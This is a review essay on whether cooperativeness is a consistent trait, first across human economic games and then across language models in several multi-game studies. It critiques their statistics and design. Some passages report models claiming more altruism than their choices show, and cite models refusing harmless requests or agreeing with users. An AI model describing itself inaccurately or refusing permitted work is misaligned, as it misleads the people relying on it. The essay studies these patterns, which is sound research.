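*Behavioral Consistency within the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, by Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and colleagues, reports results from their 2015 study of seven games. The average correlation between games was 0.22, and several pairs of games were not significantly related.

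| Study | Cooperative decisions | Correlations between them |
|---|---|---|
| Reigstad and colleagues, Norway | Giving, contributing, prisoner's dilemma | 0.05 to 0.22 |
| Reigstad and colleagues, United States, Austria, Sweden | Giving, contributing | 0.31, 0.13, 0.12 |
| Claessens and colleagues, New Zealand | Giving, sending, returning, contributing, stag hunt | 0.08 to 0.29 for most pairs |
| Haesevoets and colleagues, 2015 study | Seven games | 0.22 on average |
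| McAuliffe and colleagues, Miami | Giving, sending, returning (first round of each) | 0.37 on average |

Researchers disagree about whether correlations of this size are large or small. Haesevoets and colleagues concluded in 2015 that behaviour in one game explains, on average, only 4.84 per cent of the variance in another (0.22 squared). McAuliffe and colleagues reply that the right figure is 22 per cent. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. If one trait produces all the correlations and every game reflects it equally, each game's correlation with the trait is √0.22, or about 0.47, so the trait explains 22 per cent of the variance in each game. A person's score in one game explains only about 5 per cent of the variance in another, because it weakly indicates the trait, which in turn weakly predicts the second score.

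McAuliffe and colleagues also argue that test designers recommend average correlations of only 0.15 to 0.20 between items that measure a broad trait. That advice makes sense for a long questionnaire, but it is little help when a test has only a few games. At an average correlation of 0.22, six games have a reliability of about 0.63, and a tester would need 15 to reach 0.80. So even if people do have a single cooperative trait, measuring it well takes a fairly long test.

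People's cooperative choices may not form a single trait. Explaining choices in the 2015 study's seven games took two factors, which correlated at 0.45. McAuliffe and colleagues had 276 people, mostly students at the University of Miami, make six decisions each as dictator, sender and receiver. A one-factor model fitted badly, with an error index of 0.163, while a model with one factor for each role fitted well, at 0.034.

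This result is weaker evidence against a general trait than it may seem. Six rounds of one game are nearly the same question asked six times, so they will correlate more with one another than with other games if each game has any peculiarities of its own. The three factors also correlated with one another, between 0.53 and 0.63. A general tendency plus something specific to each game would produce this pattern. The correlations between factors are this high partly because the statistical model removes chance variation, and partly because the tasks were similar, with the same people dividing small sums with strangers in one sitting.

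### Punishment and bargaining

People who cooperate more mostly don't punish bad behavior more, even though punishing can help a group and leaves the punisher worse off. In the New Zealand data, the punishing decisions all correlated with one another, at 0.11 to 0.49, but most had no positive correlation with the cooperative ones. In Norway, punishing correlated at only 0.04 to 0.05 with giving, contributing and the prisoner's dilemma. The Norwegian estimates are not very precise, because only 95 to 241 people made both decisions in each pair.

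Norwegians who punished others did give more in only one situation, a dictator game in which stingy players could be punished by losing money (the correlation between punishing and giving was 0.27). Reigstad and colleagues suggest that people who punish expect others to do the same, so they give more to protect themselves.

The main exception is *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms* (Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie, 2017). All 340 participants chose how to divide 10 points with a partner. Half of them then saw how another player had divided points and could spend points to reduce that player's earnings. People who had given more tended to spend more points in total on this punishment, with a correlation of 0.32.

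One possible explanation is that both decisions were about the same rule. Someone who thinks a dictator should share equally has a reason to share and a reason to punish a dictator who doesn't. The New Zealand games, by contrast, also let players punish cooperators. People who favoured hierarchy between social groups punished both cooperators and defectors more, which fits Claessens and colleagues' suspicion that some players punish to come out ahead. Generous people may therefore be more likely to punish stinginess, even though they are not more willing to punish in general. Adding punishment scores to a cooperation total would combine two different things.

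The ultimatum game seems to measure both cooperation and punishment. Claessens and colleagues asked responders for the lowest offer they would accept and classed this as punishment, since a refusal hurts the proposer at the responder's own expense. Proposers' offers looked more like cooperation. The New Zealanders who favoured hierarchy offered less, just as they gave less and contributed less in other games. A 2011 study by Blanco, Engelmann and Normann also found that people who made larger offers were more likely to repay a partner's cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played in turns. There is less evidence about offers than refusals, but a single score that averages the two roles would be hard to interpret.

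### The same payoffs in a different form

Low correlations between games might reflect differences in their payoffs. If so, people should behave consistently across games with similar payoffs. Haesevoets and colleagues gave participants a series of prisoner's dilemmas, varying the size of the stakes, whether both players stood to gain equally, and how sharply the players' interests conflicted. These changes and the participants' personalities affected cooperation about equally. Still, people were considerably more consistent across these variants than the earlier work suggests they are across different games.

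In *Cooperation in public goods games predicts behaviour in incentive-matched binary dilemmas*, Mullett, McDonald and Brown (2020) did the reverse, keeping the payoffs fixed and changing the form of the task. In a public goods game, 114 people each had 20 points and stated how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by three other players. The researchers then took two possible contributions, such as 5 and 20, and presented the same payoffs as a choice between defecting and cooperating. They did this under three payoff rules, which made the public goods game a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a hawk-dove game (in which the best reply to cooperation is to defect and the best reply to defection is to cooperate).

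Someone who cares only about payoffs should make the same choice in both forms. Yet 28 per cent of responses were clear reversals, in which a person contributed fully in one form but defected in the other, or contributed little in one but cooperated in the other. Confusion doesn't seem to explain this, because leaving out 37 people who had failed practice questions or made a plainly bad choice lowered the figure only to 26 per cent.

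The rate of 28 per cent probably understates the inconsistency, because people who contributed a moderate amount could not show a clear reversal. In the four-player version, 254 of the 342 responses could have been reversals, and 95 of those (37 per cent) were. If contributions had been unrelated to later choices, the same overall rates of defection would have produced about 113 reversals, so knowing how much someone contributed helped only a little in predicting their later choices.

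Mullett and colleagues still argue for a trait. They used each person's whole pattern of contributions, instead of a single response, to predict cooperation in the other form. The prediction was significant but weak (a fit of 0.10, where 0 means no improvement over guessing the average), and it was about as good when the payoff rules differed as when they matched. They compare this to attitudes to risk. A cautious person may choose inconsistently between gambles depending on how an experimenter asks, yet still be more cautious than most people under every method.

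This reading of the results is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. A study of 114 people could easily miss a moderate advantage for matching payoffs. Even if the trait is real, changing the form of the question hid much of it, although the players and payoffs stayed the same.

### Stability over time

There is stronger evidence that people's cooperative choices are stable over time than that they form one trait. McAuliffe and colleagues invited people back at least a week later, and 200 returned. Scores on the same tasks in the two sessions correlated at 0.60 to 0.71. People who scored higher than others in the first session tended to do so again in the second, even though people became less generous on average. In the dictator game, they gave 36 per cent of their money in the first session and 29 per cent in the second, and donations to charity fell from 54 to 38 per cent of earnings.

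Reigstad and colleagues tested Norwegians in two waves about four months apart. People who had given and contributed nothing in the first wave cooperated about 30 per cent of the time in the second, compared with about 60 per cent for those who had given everything. They also calculated a stability score for each person, defined as 1 minus the absolute change in average cooperation between the waves, and found that 70.8 per cent of people in the Norwegian and American data scored above 0.67.

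Stability scores can be high even when people do not keep their relative position. For example, if everyone cooperated at a random rate between 40 and 60 per cent in each wave, every score would be at least 0.80, but the first wave would not help to predict who cooperated more in the second. The comparison of types is better evidence because it shows that people kept some of their relative position.

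In the Norwegian data, contributing to the public good in the first wave correlated at 0.24 with giving four months later, in a dictator game with punishment. Within the first wave, contributing and giving correlated at 0.22. The overlap between games seems small but lasting, since it was not obviously weaker after four months. First-wave giving correlated with second-wave giving at only 0.25, far below the retest correlations in Miami. However, the Norwegian participants waited longer between waves, each made one decision instead of six, and the second giving game added the threat of punishment.

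### Behaviour outside the games

The games could correlate because they all involve dividing an experimenter's money with strangers. The common factor would then reflect an attitude to experiments more than a cooperative trait. To test this, McAuliffe and colleagues also had participants fill in questionnaires about their own altruism, trust and trustworthiness, and choose how much of their earnings to donate to charity. They sent the questionnaires to people who knew the participants as well, and 587 relatives, friends and partners replied.

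Single games predicted personality ratings poorly. Giving in the dictator game correlated at only 0.04 with self-reported altruism and 0.03 with altruism as rated by others. Sending money in the trust game predicted trust no better. A general factor, defined as what returning money in the trust game shared with the other two decisions, did somewhat better. It correlated at 0.17 to 0.21 with altruism and trust, whether participants or their acquaintances did the rating, and at 0.33 with trustworthiness as rated by acquaintances. The acquaintances had not seen the games and had no reason to share the participants' wish to look good in a laboratory. The correlations with their ratings are probably the best evidence in the literature that what the games have in common extends beyond them.

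The general factor from the second session was a much poorer predictor of self-reports and acquaintances' ratings. Its correlation with self-reported trust fell from 0.21 to 0.00, and its correlation with trust as rated by acquaintances fell from 0.19 to 0.04. The correlation with altruism as rated by acquaintances fell only from 0.17 to 0.15, but it was no longer statistically significant, partly because fewer people had returned. McAuliffe and colleagues suspect that people first bring to the laboratory a habit of protecting their reputation, then learn that nobody there will reward or punish them. If they are right, the games measure something different once players know them well, even though the scores remain fairly stable.

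The New Zealand studies compared game behaviour with political and environmental attitudes. The cooperation factor correlated at about 0.29 with a combined measure of support for redistribution, welfare and similar policies. *Cooperative phenotype predicts climate change belief and pro-environmental behaviour* (Claessens, Kelly and colleagues, 2022) found correlations of 0.16 with belief in human-caused climate change and 0.10 with a single question about making sacrifices for the environment. It used the same game sessions, so its results are not an independent replication. Most such links are weak. The 2023 New Zealand study, citing a meta-analysis by Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, gives a range of 0.00 to 0.26 for correlations between behaviour in games and self-reported attitudes.

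Honesty-humility, a tendency to be sincere, fair and modest and to avoid exploiting others, is one of the better personality predictors of cooperation. In Zhao and colleagues' study, it correlated at 0.30 with giving in the dictator game. Compassion correlated with giving at only 0.13, and no longer predicted it once the researchers controlled for politeness. But when half the participants could spend their own points to compensate the victim of a stingy dictator, compassion predicted how much they spent (0.27) better than politeness did (0.11). Giving and compensating still correlated at 0.42. Two kinds of generosity can therefore correlate quite strongly while drawing on somewhat different traits, so a test of only one would favour one sort of generous person.

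Studies have found mixed evidence on whether people's behaviour in the field correlates with their choices in laboratory games. Mullett and colleagues list several that found a correlation and several that found none, including a systematic comparison by Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019). Stoop, Noussair and van Soest (2012) found that people cooperated in the laboratory but hardly at all in a comparable task at a recreational fishing pond. They showed that the task, not the sort of people taking part, caused the difference. It is hard to say which feature of the task mattered, because people value fish differently and anglers can see who is fishing beside them.

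On the other side, Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) had groups that managed shared forests play a public goods game. Groups with more people who cooperated when they expected others to do so had healthier forests, judged by the share of trees fit for cropping. But averaging over a group cancels out much of what is peculiar to each member, so this is only weak evidence that a game can predict what one person will do.

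## Do models that cooperate in one game cooperate in others?

In people, scores on two cooperative games typically correlate at around 0.2. To get a comparable figure for language models, researchers need many models to play many games. Affonso tested fewer models than Kumar and colleagues but used a much wider range of games. His 25 models, from seven companies, played 38 games in eight categories: cooperation, coordination, fairness, trust, negotiation, competition, risk and strategic depth. The models differed enormously in how much they cooperated. He reports much less about whether the more cooperative models also trust more, give more or bargain more gently, and those results are mixed.

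### A wide spread in cooperation

Affonso's cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which a model made the cooperative choice, averaged over ten games. Four are prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, three are public goods games and one is the commons game. In the ninth, diners each choose a cheap or an expensive dish and split the bill equally. In the tenth, players decide whether to go to a bar that is worth visiting only if fewer than 60 per cent of them go.

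OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 1.5 per cent of rounds, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 71.5 per cent. Models varied about as much in trust. On an index from 0 to 1, based on three games about relying on a partner, GPT-5 Nano scored 0.03 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.66.

The models were far more alike in other categories. Coordination scores ran from 0.62 to 0.85, and an index of competitiveness from 0.28 to 0.38. Affonso measures the spread with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth, while the published cooperation rates give about 0.52. He infers that all models learn the logic of competition from much the same text, and that each company's later training shapes how far they cooperate. He may be right, but he tested only finished models, so he couldn't separate the effects of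 the two stages of training.

Similar scores can also be poor ones. *Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Akata, Schulz and colleagues, found that models did well in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and similar games but poorly in games that require coordination. Affonso adopted the paper's prompt format.

The cooperation rate also depends heavily on one game, the prisoner's dilemma, at least for the nine most advanced models. These models faced 13 scripted opponents in that game and seem to have faced three in each of the other cooperation games. If all four versions of the dilemma used all 13 opponents, they made up 52 of about 70 matches. Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation rate of 71.5 per cent would then be mostly a prisoner's dilemma score, and we couldn't conclude from it that the model cooperates across different kinds of game.

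### Do trust and bargaining go with cooperation?

Affonso describes trust as running parallel to cooperation. GPT-5 Nano comes last on both, and Anthropic's Opus models come first. But his supplement gives average cooperation and trust for each of the seven companies, and across them the two correlate at only about 0.1. The correlation is this low because of Meta's only model in the study, LLaMA 3.3 70B, which cooperated in just 19.9 per cent of rounds but scored 0.59 on trust, above the Anthropic average of 0.57. Without it, the correlation is about 0.8. Seven averages, three of them based on a single model, are too few to show whether trust and cooperation go together, and the scores at the two extremes aren't enough to show that they do.

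Affonso reports no link between how often models cooperate and how much they demand when bargaining. In the Nash demand game, two players each demand a share of 100 tokens at the same time. Each gets what they demanded if the total is 100 or less, and otherwise both get nothing. In negotiation games between models, demands fell between 32 and 51 per cent of the total, whatever the models' cooperation rates. Affonso concludes that cooperativeness and aggressiveness in bargaining are separate dimensions, and that a model that cooperates 70 per cent of the time does not demand less.

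The evidence doesn't support that conclusion very well. Only sixteen of the models played against one another, and the most cooperative of those, Gemini 3 Flash, cooperated in 56.8 per cent of rounds. The comparison included none of the models that cooperate around 70 per cent of the time. Elsewhere in the paper, Affonso reports that Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41 per cent and that OpenAI's newest models demanded more and offered less in the ultimatum game. If that pattern holds, the more cooperative models may well demand less and offer more when they bargain.

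The paper has no table of correlations between games, which would help here. It does include a principal component analysis, in which the first component explained 24.8 per cent of the variance and the second 10.1 per cent. Affonso connects the two with prosociality and strategic competence. However, the scores in the analysis mostly describe the pattern of a model's choices, such as how varied and consistent they were and how they changed at the end. They don't directly measure how much a model cooperated, trusted or gave. Some scores also overlap by definition, since a model that nearly always picks the same option will score low on variety and high on consistency. Affonso reports no comparison with random data, so it is unclear how many components reflect more than noise.

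Affonso set out to learn whether a model that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma also trusts and makes fair offers. His is the largest multi-game dataset described here, but he does not report the correlations needed to answer that question. He has published every choice the models made, so another researcher could calculate the correlations.

### Similar averages, different rules of play

Two models with the same cooperation rate may follow different rules. Affonso calculated how often each model cooperated right after its partner cooperated and right after its partner defected. He also tracked cooperation in each of the ten rounds. The last round is especially informative because the partner has no chance to retaliate if the model defects.

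| Model | Average cooperation (%) | After partner cooperated (%) | After partner defected (%) | Final round (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9 | 91.7 | 4.1 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

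Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 have almost the same average cooperation rate, but Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in the final round about half as often as Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1 per cent of ninth rounds and never in the tenth. It might not cooperate at all in a one-off interaction, even though its average makes it look fairly cooperative.

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 per cent of final rounds, compared with the 10 to 20 per cent usual for people. Affonso suggests that the Anthropic models may treat cooperation as worth doing for its own sake, though he allows that they may simply not reason backwards from the end of the game. A third possibility is that Opus copies its partner regardless of the round number. It cooperated in 40 of 72 ninth rounds and 41 of 72 tenth rounds, so the approaching end seems to have made no difference. If it followed its usual rule in the final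 round, about six in ten opponents must have cooperated in the round before. It is hard to tell from the choices alone whether this behaviour reflects a value or a habit.

If models cooperate at the end out of concern for the other player, those that do so most should also give the most in the dictator game, where the other player can't give anything back either. Affonso collected both kinds of data but doesn't report the comparison.

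GPT-4.1 Mini and Ministral 14B cooperated less often, in 38.5 and 37.5 per cent of rounds. GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated 62.9 per cent of the time after its partner cooperated and 5.6 per cent after a defection. Ministral's rates were 48.3 and 24.1 per cent, so its choices depended less on its partner's and it would be easier to exploit. LLaMA 3.3 70B seemed to respond in the opposite direction, cooperating 14.3 per cent of the time after cooperation and 22.2 per cent after defection.

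The LLaMA result may be an artifact of how Affonso pooled the rounds of all ten games. A model that ignored its partner in every game would still appear to reward defection in the pooled figures if it cooperated most in the games where its partners cooperated least.

Affonso's label for the Gemini 3 models, "grudge-holders", is also doubtful. He bases it on how rarely they cooperate straight after a partner's defection, and compares them to a player who never forgives. But a player who copies the partner's last move also never cooperates straight after a defection. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to check whether the player cooperates again once the partner does, as only the copier would. GPT-4.1 cooperated after only 1.5 per cent of defections, less often than Gemini 3 Pro, yet Affonso didn't class it as a grudge-holder.

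### Unequal opponents

The 25 cooperation rates come from two experiments. In the first, Affonso had sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, play against one another, against copies of themselves and against scripted opponents, with five trials planned for each combination. In the second, nine frontier models played only against the scripted opponents, with one trial per combination. The scripts included always cooperating, always defecting, choosing at random and copying the other player's last move. Anthropic's four most cooperative models were all in the second experiment. Its two Haiku models, which cooperated in 39 to 40 per cent of rounds, were in the first.

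Affonso takes the 30-point gap between these two groups as a sign that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative. But the groups also had different partners. Claude Opus 4.6's partner had cooperated in the previous round 72 per cent of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5's partner had done so 50 per cent of the time. Both models mostly repay cooperation and punish defection, so a more cooperative partner would raise either model's score.

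The published figures give a rough idea of how much this matters. Leaving out first rounds, Opus cooperated 68 per cent of the time and Haiku 37 per cent. If Haiku had kept its own responses but met cooperation as often as Opus did, its rate would have been

0.72 × 68.5 + 0.28 × 5.1 ≈ 51 per cent.

That would close nearly half of the gap. The calculation probably overstates the effect, because partners also react to the model. GPT-5.3 faced the same kinds of scripted partner as Opus, but they cooperated only 53 per cent of the time, presumably because they retaliated when it defected. Opus's partners were therefore cooperating partly in response to its own cooperation. Still, part of the jump between Anthropic's tiers could easily come from the design, and running Haiku through the frontier experiment would show how much.

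The frontier results are also imprecise because each combination had only one trial. The 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 63.8 to 79.3, while the scores of the four leading Anthropic models span only 2.5 points, so their order is not reliable.

Some of the reported numbers don't agree with each other. Affonso describes about 54,560 trials in the first experiment and 3,300 in the second, which add up to 57,860, but he gives the total as 51,906. The counts for individual models add up to 51,906, with 47,969 in the first experiment and 3,937 in the second. In the first experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash has 4,532 trials and Qwen 3.5 Flash only 1,529, although the design called for every model to play every other. The counts may differ because each game is counted for only one of its two players. But if trials are missing, the sixteen models also faced different mixtures of games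 and partners. The company averages are also inaccurate. Anthropic's six models average 60.2 per cent, not the 55.2 per cent listed, though correcting this hardly changes the correlations with trust.

Some of the published rules can't be right. In one strategic game, two players each request between 11 and 20 dollars, and both get their request if the total is 20 or less, but the lowest possible total is 22. Under the supplement's rules for the public goods games, the group's contributions are multiplied by 0.8, 0.5 or 0.3 and then shared among the four players. A contribution of 10 tokens would then return at most 8 to the whole group, so contributing would hurt the group. Affonso probably meant that each player receives that fraction of the total, as is usual in such games. The software may have used the correct rule, but anyone reusing the data would want to check.

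Even after a partner had cooperated, GPT-5 Nano almost never did, while Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always did. Different partners can't plausibly account for a gap that large, but smaller differences between models from the two experiments deserve much less trust.

### From one generation to the next

Comparisons between successive models in the same experiment are safer, and they show large changes in both directions. Cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent to 38.5 and then 6.3 across OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini, and from 15.1 per cent to 1.5 across its Nano models. It rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3 per cent for version 2.0 to 28.5 for version 2.5 and 56.8 for version 3.

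Affonso reports a 33-fold decline in cooperation among OpenAI's models, but he gets that figure by comparing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, a model from a smaller class. By his own numbers, a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would see cooperation fall about eightfold. He warns that defection would increase 33-fold in that upgrade, but it would rise from about 50 to 94 per cent of rounds, which is not quite double. That rise is still a drastic change for anyone who chose the older model because it cooperated.

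The larger models don't show a steady trend from one version to the next. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cooperated in 53.7 per cent of rounds, GPT-5.3 in 23.0 and GPT-5.4 in 48.4. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 56.2 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 35.7. Anthropic's models barely changed between versions 4.5 and 4.6, with Sonnet going from 69.0 to 70.9 per cent and Opus from 70.4 to 71.5.

Affonso calls the company the dominant predictor of cooperation, which is surprising given all this variation within companies. By his published rates, differences between companies account for about 40 per cent of the variance between models. Sorting the 25 models into seven groups at random would account for 25 per cent on average, so knowing a model's company is rather less informative than the 40 per cent figure suggests. Anthropic's models may be an exception. When Affonso compared the wording of the models'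 reasoning, Anthropic's six models closely resembled one another, while OpenAI's were generally closer to other companies' models than to one another.

These shifts mean that a cooperation score can't be carried over from a model to its successor. They don't show that any single model's disposition is unstable, because each generation has a new set of weights. They would also provide a good test of whether cooperative behaviours go together, such as whether trust and generosity fell when cooperation in OpenAI's Mini line fell by 44 points. But the published tables give trust only as company averages, apart from the extremes.

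The newest models in this study from the three main companies, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all had successors by October 2026. The study also includes older models, such as GPT-4o Mini and LLaMA 3.3 70B.

### Does the order of models hold in other studies?

Several smaller studies gave the same models more than one prosocial test. Each study covered five or six models, which is too few for a precise correlation but enough to check whether the same models rank highest on each test.

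*How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested the leading chatbots of five companies in six games, five of which had some prosocial element, and collected 50 answers per game from each chatbot. In the prisoner's dilemma, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2 always cooperated, while GPT-4o cooperated 94 per cent of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 60 per cent. Yet in the ultimatum game Gemini often offered $90 to $99 out of $100, far more than the equal split most of the others chose. It was also among the more trusting investors, sending an average of $51.20, compared with $50 for most models and $53.20 for Claude.

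Gemini was the least cooperative model in one game and the most generous in another. The other chatbots could hardly be ranked, because most of them gave the same answers. Three tied at 100 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma, and most contributed half their money to the public good. Gemini may also have misunderstood the game in which it made huge offers. If it confused the amount it offered with the amount it kept, it would appear extremely generous while trying to keep nearly everything.

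Xie and colleagues also measured how consistent each chatbot was across games. They assumed that a player cares about a weighted mix of its own payoff and its partner's, and calculated how well each possible weight explained the player's choices in each game. If a player had one fixed attitude, each weight would explain its choices about equally well in every game. In the simpler version of the calculation, the average disagreement between games ranged from 0.108 for Mistral Large 2 to 0.143 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and was 0.114 for people. The human figure pools many people's choices, which should look less consistent than a single player's. Some chatbots were even less consistent, which suggests that no single weight on the partner's payoff explains their choices well.

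Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of behaviour in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*. They gave five models the personas of 104 people, each described by demographic details and personality traits. The simulated people then rated their willingness to help, donate, volunteer, cooperate, share information and recycle on a seven-point scale. These ratings are stated intentions rather than choices that require a sacrifice. GPT-3.5 had the highest average, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B were in the middle, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 8B were lower.

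Llama stayed at the bottom of the order, giving the most cautious ratings throughout, but the middle of the order was less consistent. Qwen was willing to cooperate when it had to give up little or when the public benefited, but it was much less willing to share.

The same models then watched one player divide $30 unfairly with another. They could accept the division and keep a $10 reward, or give up part of the reward to wipe out the unfair player's earnings. DeepSeek-V3, which ranked near the bottom on intentions, punished most often and largely ignored how much it had to give up. Qwen, which ranked in the middle on intentions, hardly ever punished. Zhou and colleagues treat punishment as a sign of sensitivity to unfairness, but the models' ranking on punishment clearly differed from their ranking on willingness to help. This mismatch is not unique to models, since people who cooperate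 more mostly don't punish more either.

The best evidence that models keep the same ranking comes from a single game. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models play both roles in the ultimatum game, with stakes from $10 to $10,000. The models stated how much they would offer as proposers and the smallest share they would accept as responders.

| Model | Average offer (% of total) | Smallest acceptable share (%) |
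|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33.1 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | 10.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | 36.3 |

The models rank similarly in the two roles, with a rank correlation of 0.77, although six models are too few to rule out chance. Models that offered more also tended to demand more, and a model that demands 46.7 per cent turns down many deals that would leave both sides better off, so generosity may not explain the similarity. Both roles may partly measure how closely a model follows textbook game theory, which has more to do with reasoning than with kindness. The theory recommends offering almost nothing and accepting almost anything. GPT-5 mini did both and often explained its choices in those terms.

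Even within this game, a model's generosity ranking could change a lot with its role. Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92 per cent of 10 dollars when it played for itself against another AI, but only about 20 per cent when it was advising a person in the same position. By Araujo and Uhlig's estimates, it went from the most generous of the six models to the second least generous.

Two of these models also appear in Affonso's study. GPT-5 mini came near the bottom in both, which fits the idea of a general tendency. Llama 3.3 70B fits less well, because it rarely cooperated in Affonso's dilemmas but scored high on trust there and was generous to other AIs in the ultimatum game. Perhaps it is willing to hand over money but poor at dilemmas. This is only one model, though, and the games' wording differed between the two studies.

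All of these tests rely largely on games or tasks that researchers have used for decades. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) argue in *GENSTRAT* that evaluators can't confidently generalise from such fixed games to the varied situations in which companies use models. A more direct way to test a few scores is to check whether they predict how a model behaves in situations it has not yet faced.

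Za, Panos and Čuhel studied more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (2026). They used 5 to 10 calibration scenarios to predict how models would behave in held-out scenarios, with an average R² of 0.51 and a maximum of 0.70. At an R² of 0.51, the predictions have about half the squared error of always guessing the average, which is a good result for such a short test.

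It supports the claim that a few tests can predict a good deal, but they could do so even if cooperativeness weren't one trait. Some models wouldn't even have to be consistently more cooperative than others. Two models that respond to payoffs in exactly the same way would be equally cooperative, and their behavior would still be predictable.

Za and colleagues also found that models seemed to cooperate more with copies of themselves, and traced this to what the models inferred about the other player's choices. The models cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were likely to match their own. In a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 point for mutual defection, a player who expects the other to make the same choice expects to score more by cooperating. Two models with the same attitude to other players could therefore behave very differently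 in the same game because they expect different choices from the other player.

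## Do models act as cooperatively as they say they would?

Asking a model how cooperative it is takes much less work than having it play a set of games. Researchers have tried three kinds of measure. In a self-report, the model describes itself. Measures of association or approval test what it considers good, such as whether it thinks well of someone who helps a stranger. Behavioural measures record what it chooses. If all three reflected one disposition, they would rank models in roughly the same order and so show convergent validity.

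So far, models mostly don't act as cooperatively as they say they would. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because none of the studies below compares a model's questionnaire answers with how it plays a prisoner's dilemma or a public goods game.

### Three measures of altruism

The closest study, *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025), tested altruism in 24 models from nine companies, using all three kinds of measure. For the behavioural measure, Andric wrote 17 scenarios with a selfish and a generous option, such as whether a friend with $100 should keep or donate all of it. Models picked the generous option 65.6 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 47.9 per cent for Mistral Nemo to 85.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

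For the self-report, each model rated 15 statements from 1 to 7. One statement was that the model usually encourages users to do small favours. Andric converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and the average was 77.5 per cent.

The third measure adapts the implicit association test. In people, this test compares how fast someone sorts words under different pairings. A person who sorts faster when "self" goes with pleasant words than when "other" does presumably favours the self. Models have no comparable reaction times, so Andric had them sort 32 words into "self-interest" and "other-interest" and calculated

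bias = P(positive word → other) + P(negative word → self) − 1.

The average score was 0.87 out of 1. But the positive words included "selfless" and "generous", and the negative ones "selfish" and "self-serving", so any model that knows what the words mean should score close to 1. Andric accepts that his version is closer to a test of word associations than of unconscious attitudes. Ten of the 24 models scored above 0.9, which leaves little variation to correlate with other measures.

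| Measures compared | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Associations and choices | 0.22 | −0.19 to 0.57 |
| Associations and self-report | 0.34 | −0.06 to 0.65 |
| Self-report and choices | 0.36 | −0.04 to 0.66 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, but the study was too small to support Andric's conclusion that measuring what models say about their values doesn't predict what they will do. With 24 models, it had a 0.71 chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.50. By the same calculation, it had only about a 0.41 chance of detecting one of 0.36, the size it found. Small samples can also be badly misleading here. In a pilot with eight models, associations and choices correlated at −0.63, but in the full study the correlation was positive.

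The estimate for self-report could also be too high. One model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored very low on both self-report and choices. Without it, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.24 instead of 0.36.

The choice measure is also coarse. Each model answered every scenario three times, but at a temperature of 0.1, where repeated answers rarely differ. A different choice in a single scenario would therefore move a model's score by about 6 points, and half of the models score between 62.5 and 70.8 per cent. A score this rough would correlate weakly even with an accurate self-description.

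Andric's main finding is that models claim to be more cooperative than their choices show. Self-reports exceeded choices by 11.9 percentage points on average (95 per cent interval 7.1 to 16.7), and 18 of the 24 models over-claimed by more than 5 points. Grok 4 Fast's self-report was 89 per cent, but it chose generously 56 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 8B under-claimed, with a self-report of 45 per cent and generous choices 62.5 per cent of the time.

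The gap is statistically reliable but hard to interpret, because the two scales have no common unit. A model that answers 6 out of 7 throughout scores 83 per cent, but that score is not a prediction that it will pick the generous option 83 per cent of the time. The gap would have been wider with harder scenarios and would have closed with easier ones. Andric recommends asking models to predict their own behaviour, which would solve this problem if the predictions were about the same scenarios.

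In any case, a short test depends on the correlation, which a uniform gap wouldn't affect and which Andric's data leave very uncertain.

### A questionnaire written for language models

Self-reports may predict behaviour poorly because the questions come from human psychology and human traits don't describe how models differ. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 new items about behaviours on which models are known to vary, such as agreeing with the user, refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested detail. The items were 240 statements to rate from 1 to 5 and 60 scenarios with four possible responses each. Models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every item 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation.

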